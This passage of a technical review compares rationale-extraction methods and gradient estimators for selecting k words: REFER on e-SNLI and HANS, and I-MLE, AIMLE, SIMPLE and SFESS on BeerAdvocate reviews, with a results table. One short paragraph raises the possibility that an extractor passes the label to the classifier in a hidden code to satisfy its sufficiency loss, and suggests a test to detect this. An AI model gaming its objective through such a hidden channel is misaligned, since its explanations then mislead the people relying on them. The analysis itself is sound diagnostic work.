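REFER's sufficiency of 0.040 on e-SNLI is surprisingly good. One pair of sentences that Ghasemi Madani and Minervini print has 17 words, so a budget of 1 or 5 per cent allows one word at most. If they averaged over the same five budgets as Chan and colleagues, the five drops in probability add up to 0.2, so the drop with a single word can't exceed 0.2 unless a larger budget gave a negative value. That is a small drop, given that deciding whether one sentence follows from another normally requires words from both.

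Some single words do give the answer away in this dataset. The paper mentions that "friends" and "old" often appear in hypotheses that neither follow from the premise nor contradict it. The extractor could also be passing the label to the classifier in a private code, which would be worse. It reads the whole pair, and REFER's sufficiency loss rewards it for any choice of words that lets the classifier recover the label. UNIREX's extractor never gets that reward when it is a separate model from the classifier. With faithfulness losses alone, REFER's sufficiency reached 0.000 on both datasets. Its agreement with gold rationales on e-SNLI (area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.596, compared with 0.871 when it also learned from those rationales. A code would produce this pattern, but so would giveaway words that annotators did not mark. An evaluator trained on random masks, like EVAL-X,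 could help distinguish the two.

Results on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that mislead classifiers which rely on word overlap, suggest that the explanation losses did not change the classifier's reasoning much. Training on e-SNLI with these losses made the rationales match the classifier better on HANS, improving sufficiency from 0.305 to 0.071 and comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320. But accuracy went from 67.1 to 66.1 per cent, so word overlap misled the classifier about as often as before.

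### The same beer reviews, different estimators

The papers on the estimators themselves compare gradients more cleanly. *Implicit MLE* set up a test on the BeerAdvocate reviews, and the papers on AIMLE and SIMPLE, a later estimator, reused it. A network picks exactly $k$ words from a review, and a predictor estimates one aspect's rating from them. The methods compared include L2X, Xie and Ermon's chain of softmaxes, the straight-through estimator and perturbation estimators.

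Minervini and colleagues trained on 70,000 reviews for aroma, using a small network of four convolutional layers and one dense layer. They divided a further 10,000 reviews into validation and test halves in ten ways and trained a model for each split. The error is the mean squared error of the predicted rating, times 100. Precision, measured on 993 reviews, is the percentage of selected words that annotators had marked as being about aroma. Each cell gives the error, followed by the precision with its standard deviation over the ten models.

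| Estimator | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of softmaxes | 2.52 / 55.5 ± 2.3 | 2.54 / 44.5 ± 3.0 | 2.71 / 37.2 ± 1.4 |
| Straight-through | 4.66 / 44.6 ± 0.5 | 4.31 / 39.6 ± 0.3 | 4.06 / 36.3 ± 0.2 |
| Stochastic softmax tricks | 4.79 / 56.9 ± 3.8 | 5.21 / 24.3 ± 12.5 | 5.79 / 24.6 ± 9.8 |
| I-MLE, one-sided | 2.41 / 53.7 ± 5.6 | 2.37 / 48.2 ± 2.2 | 2.41 / 41.9 ± 1.5 |
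| I-MLE, two-sided | 2.27 / 50.9 ± 5.5 | 2.26 / 45.3 ± 3.1 | 2.51 / 40.1 ± 7.2 |
| AIMLE, one-sided | 2.50 / 44.7 ± 6.9 | 2.40 / 48.4 ± 2.0 | 2.41 / 41.7 ± 2.2 |
| AIMLE, two-sided | 2.39 / 62.1 ± 2.1 | 2.42 / 53.3 ± 2.3 | 2.47 / 47.1 ± 2.9 |

(Stochastic softmax tricks are a family of relaxations from 2020 that extend the Gumbel-softmax to structured choices.)

Two-sided AIMLE has the highest precision at every length, about five points above the next best method. This is the strongest evidence for REFER's choice of estimator, since the task, the network and the number of words are the same for all methods. The straight-through estimator's error is nearly twice that of the perturbation estimators. The straight-through estimator's precision hardly varies between the ten models, which suggests that its error comes from bias, because noise would make the results vary.

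Two-sided I-MLE has the lowest prediction error with 5 and 10 words, but its precision in selecting words is 8 to 11 points below that of two-sided AIMLE. Its precision is also below that of one-sided I-MLE at every length. A better gradient helps the extractor lower the prediction error, and selecting words about smell is only one way to do that.

I-MLE's settings here show how much the step matters. Minervini and colleagues tried steps of 10, 100 and 1,000 and picked the largest for every length. The derivatives are probably small, since the loss is only about 0.02, so a step of 1,000 would not necessarily outweigh the scores. The settings they report for two-sided I-MLE also have a noise temperature of zero, which means no noise. On this task, a large step apparently did what noise does in the derivation.

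All of these precision figures are low. Lei and colleagues' system reached 95 per cent for smell at a similar length, despite its noisy REINFORCE gradients. Its recurrent network, variable length and preference for consecutive words seem to affect precision far more than switching from the worst estimator in the table to the best.

### SIMPLE and a return to REINFORCE

Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, avoid the step size altogether. Their estimator draws a hard mask with exactly $k$ ones, with the probability of each mask proportional to $e^{\text{total score}}$, and passes it to the predictor. In the backward pass it uses the derivatives of $\mu(s)$, the exact probability that each word is in the sample:

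$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \approx \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial s}\, g.$$

I-MLE approximates this product by comparing two masks, while SIMPLE computes it. The probabilities come from a table like the one that Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues use. SIMPLE is a straight-through estimator whose soft mask contains each word's exact probability of being selected under the distribution it samples from. It is still somewhat biased because it treats a change in a word's probability as an equal change in the word's mask entry.

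With the running example's scores as logits and the same mask derivatives, SIMPLE's gradient is +0.02, +0.03, +0.02, +0.09 and −0.16. SIMPLE gives every word a nonzero gradient from a single sample, whereas I-MLE gives each word either a full unit or zero.

In a small test with a known exact gradient, Ahmed and colleagues found that their estimator had lower bias and variance than others, including the straight-through Gumbel-softmax when choosing a single item. They also report better results on the beer reviews. *Scalable Subset Sampling with Neural Conditional Poisson Networks* (2023) reports a further improvement on explaining text and image models, using a sampler whose computation does not grow with the size of the rationale. This method can also learn $k$ from gradients, whereas REFER had to choose it by grid search.

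These estimators may not have an advantage over REINFORCE. *SFESS* (Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour, 2025) returns to REINFORCE for choosing exactly $k$ items. It computes the gradient of the mask's log-probability with a fast Fourier transform and draws 32 masks per input, using the average loss of the other 31 as the baseline for each mask. Its results were comparable to those of I-MLE, SIMPLE and the relaxed samplers on selecting pixels, compressing images and choosing neighbours for classification.

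Wijk and colleagues present their estimator as unbiased, which is true if the masks are drawn from the exact distribution. In practice they use Gumbel noise to draw approximate samples, which is faster but introduces some bias. The estimator's clearest advantage is that, as always with REINFORCE, the predictor need not be differentiable.

They did not test rationale extraction, where drawing many masks would take much more compute. With their small image networks, 32 masks took little more time than one. With UNIREX's losses, drawing 32 masks for each of the five budgets would take 320 Transformer runs on masked inputs per training text instead of ten. AIMLE, by contrast, adds only a few more top-k selections.
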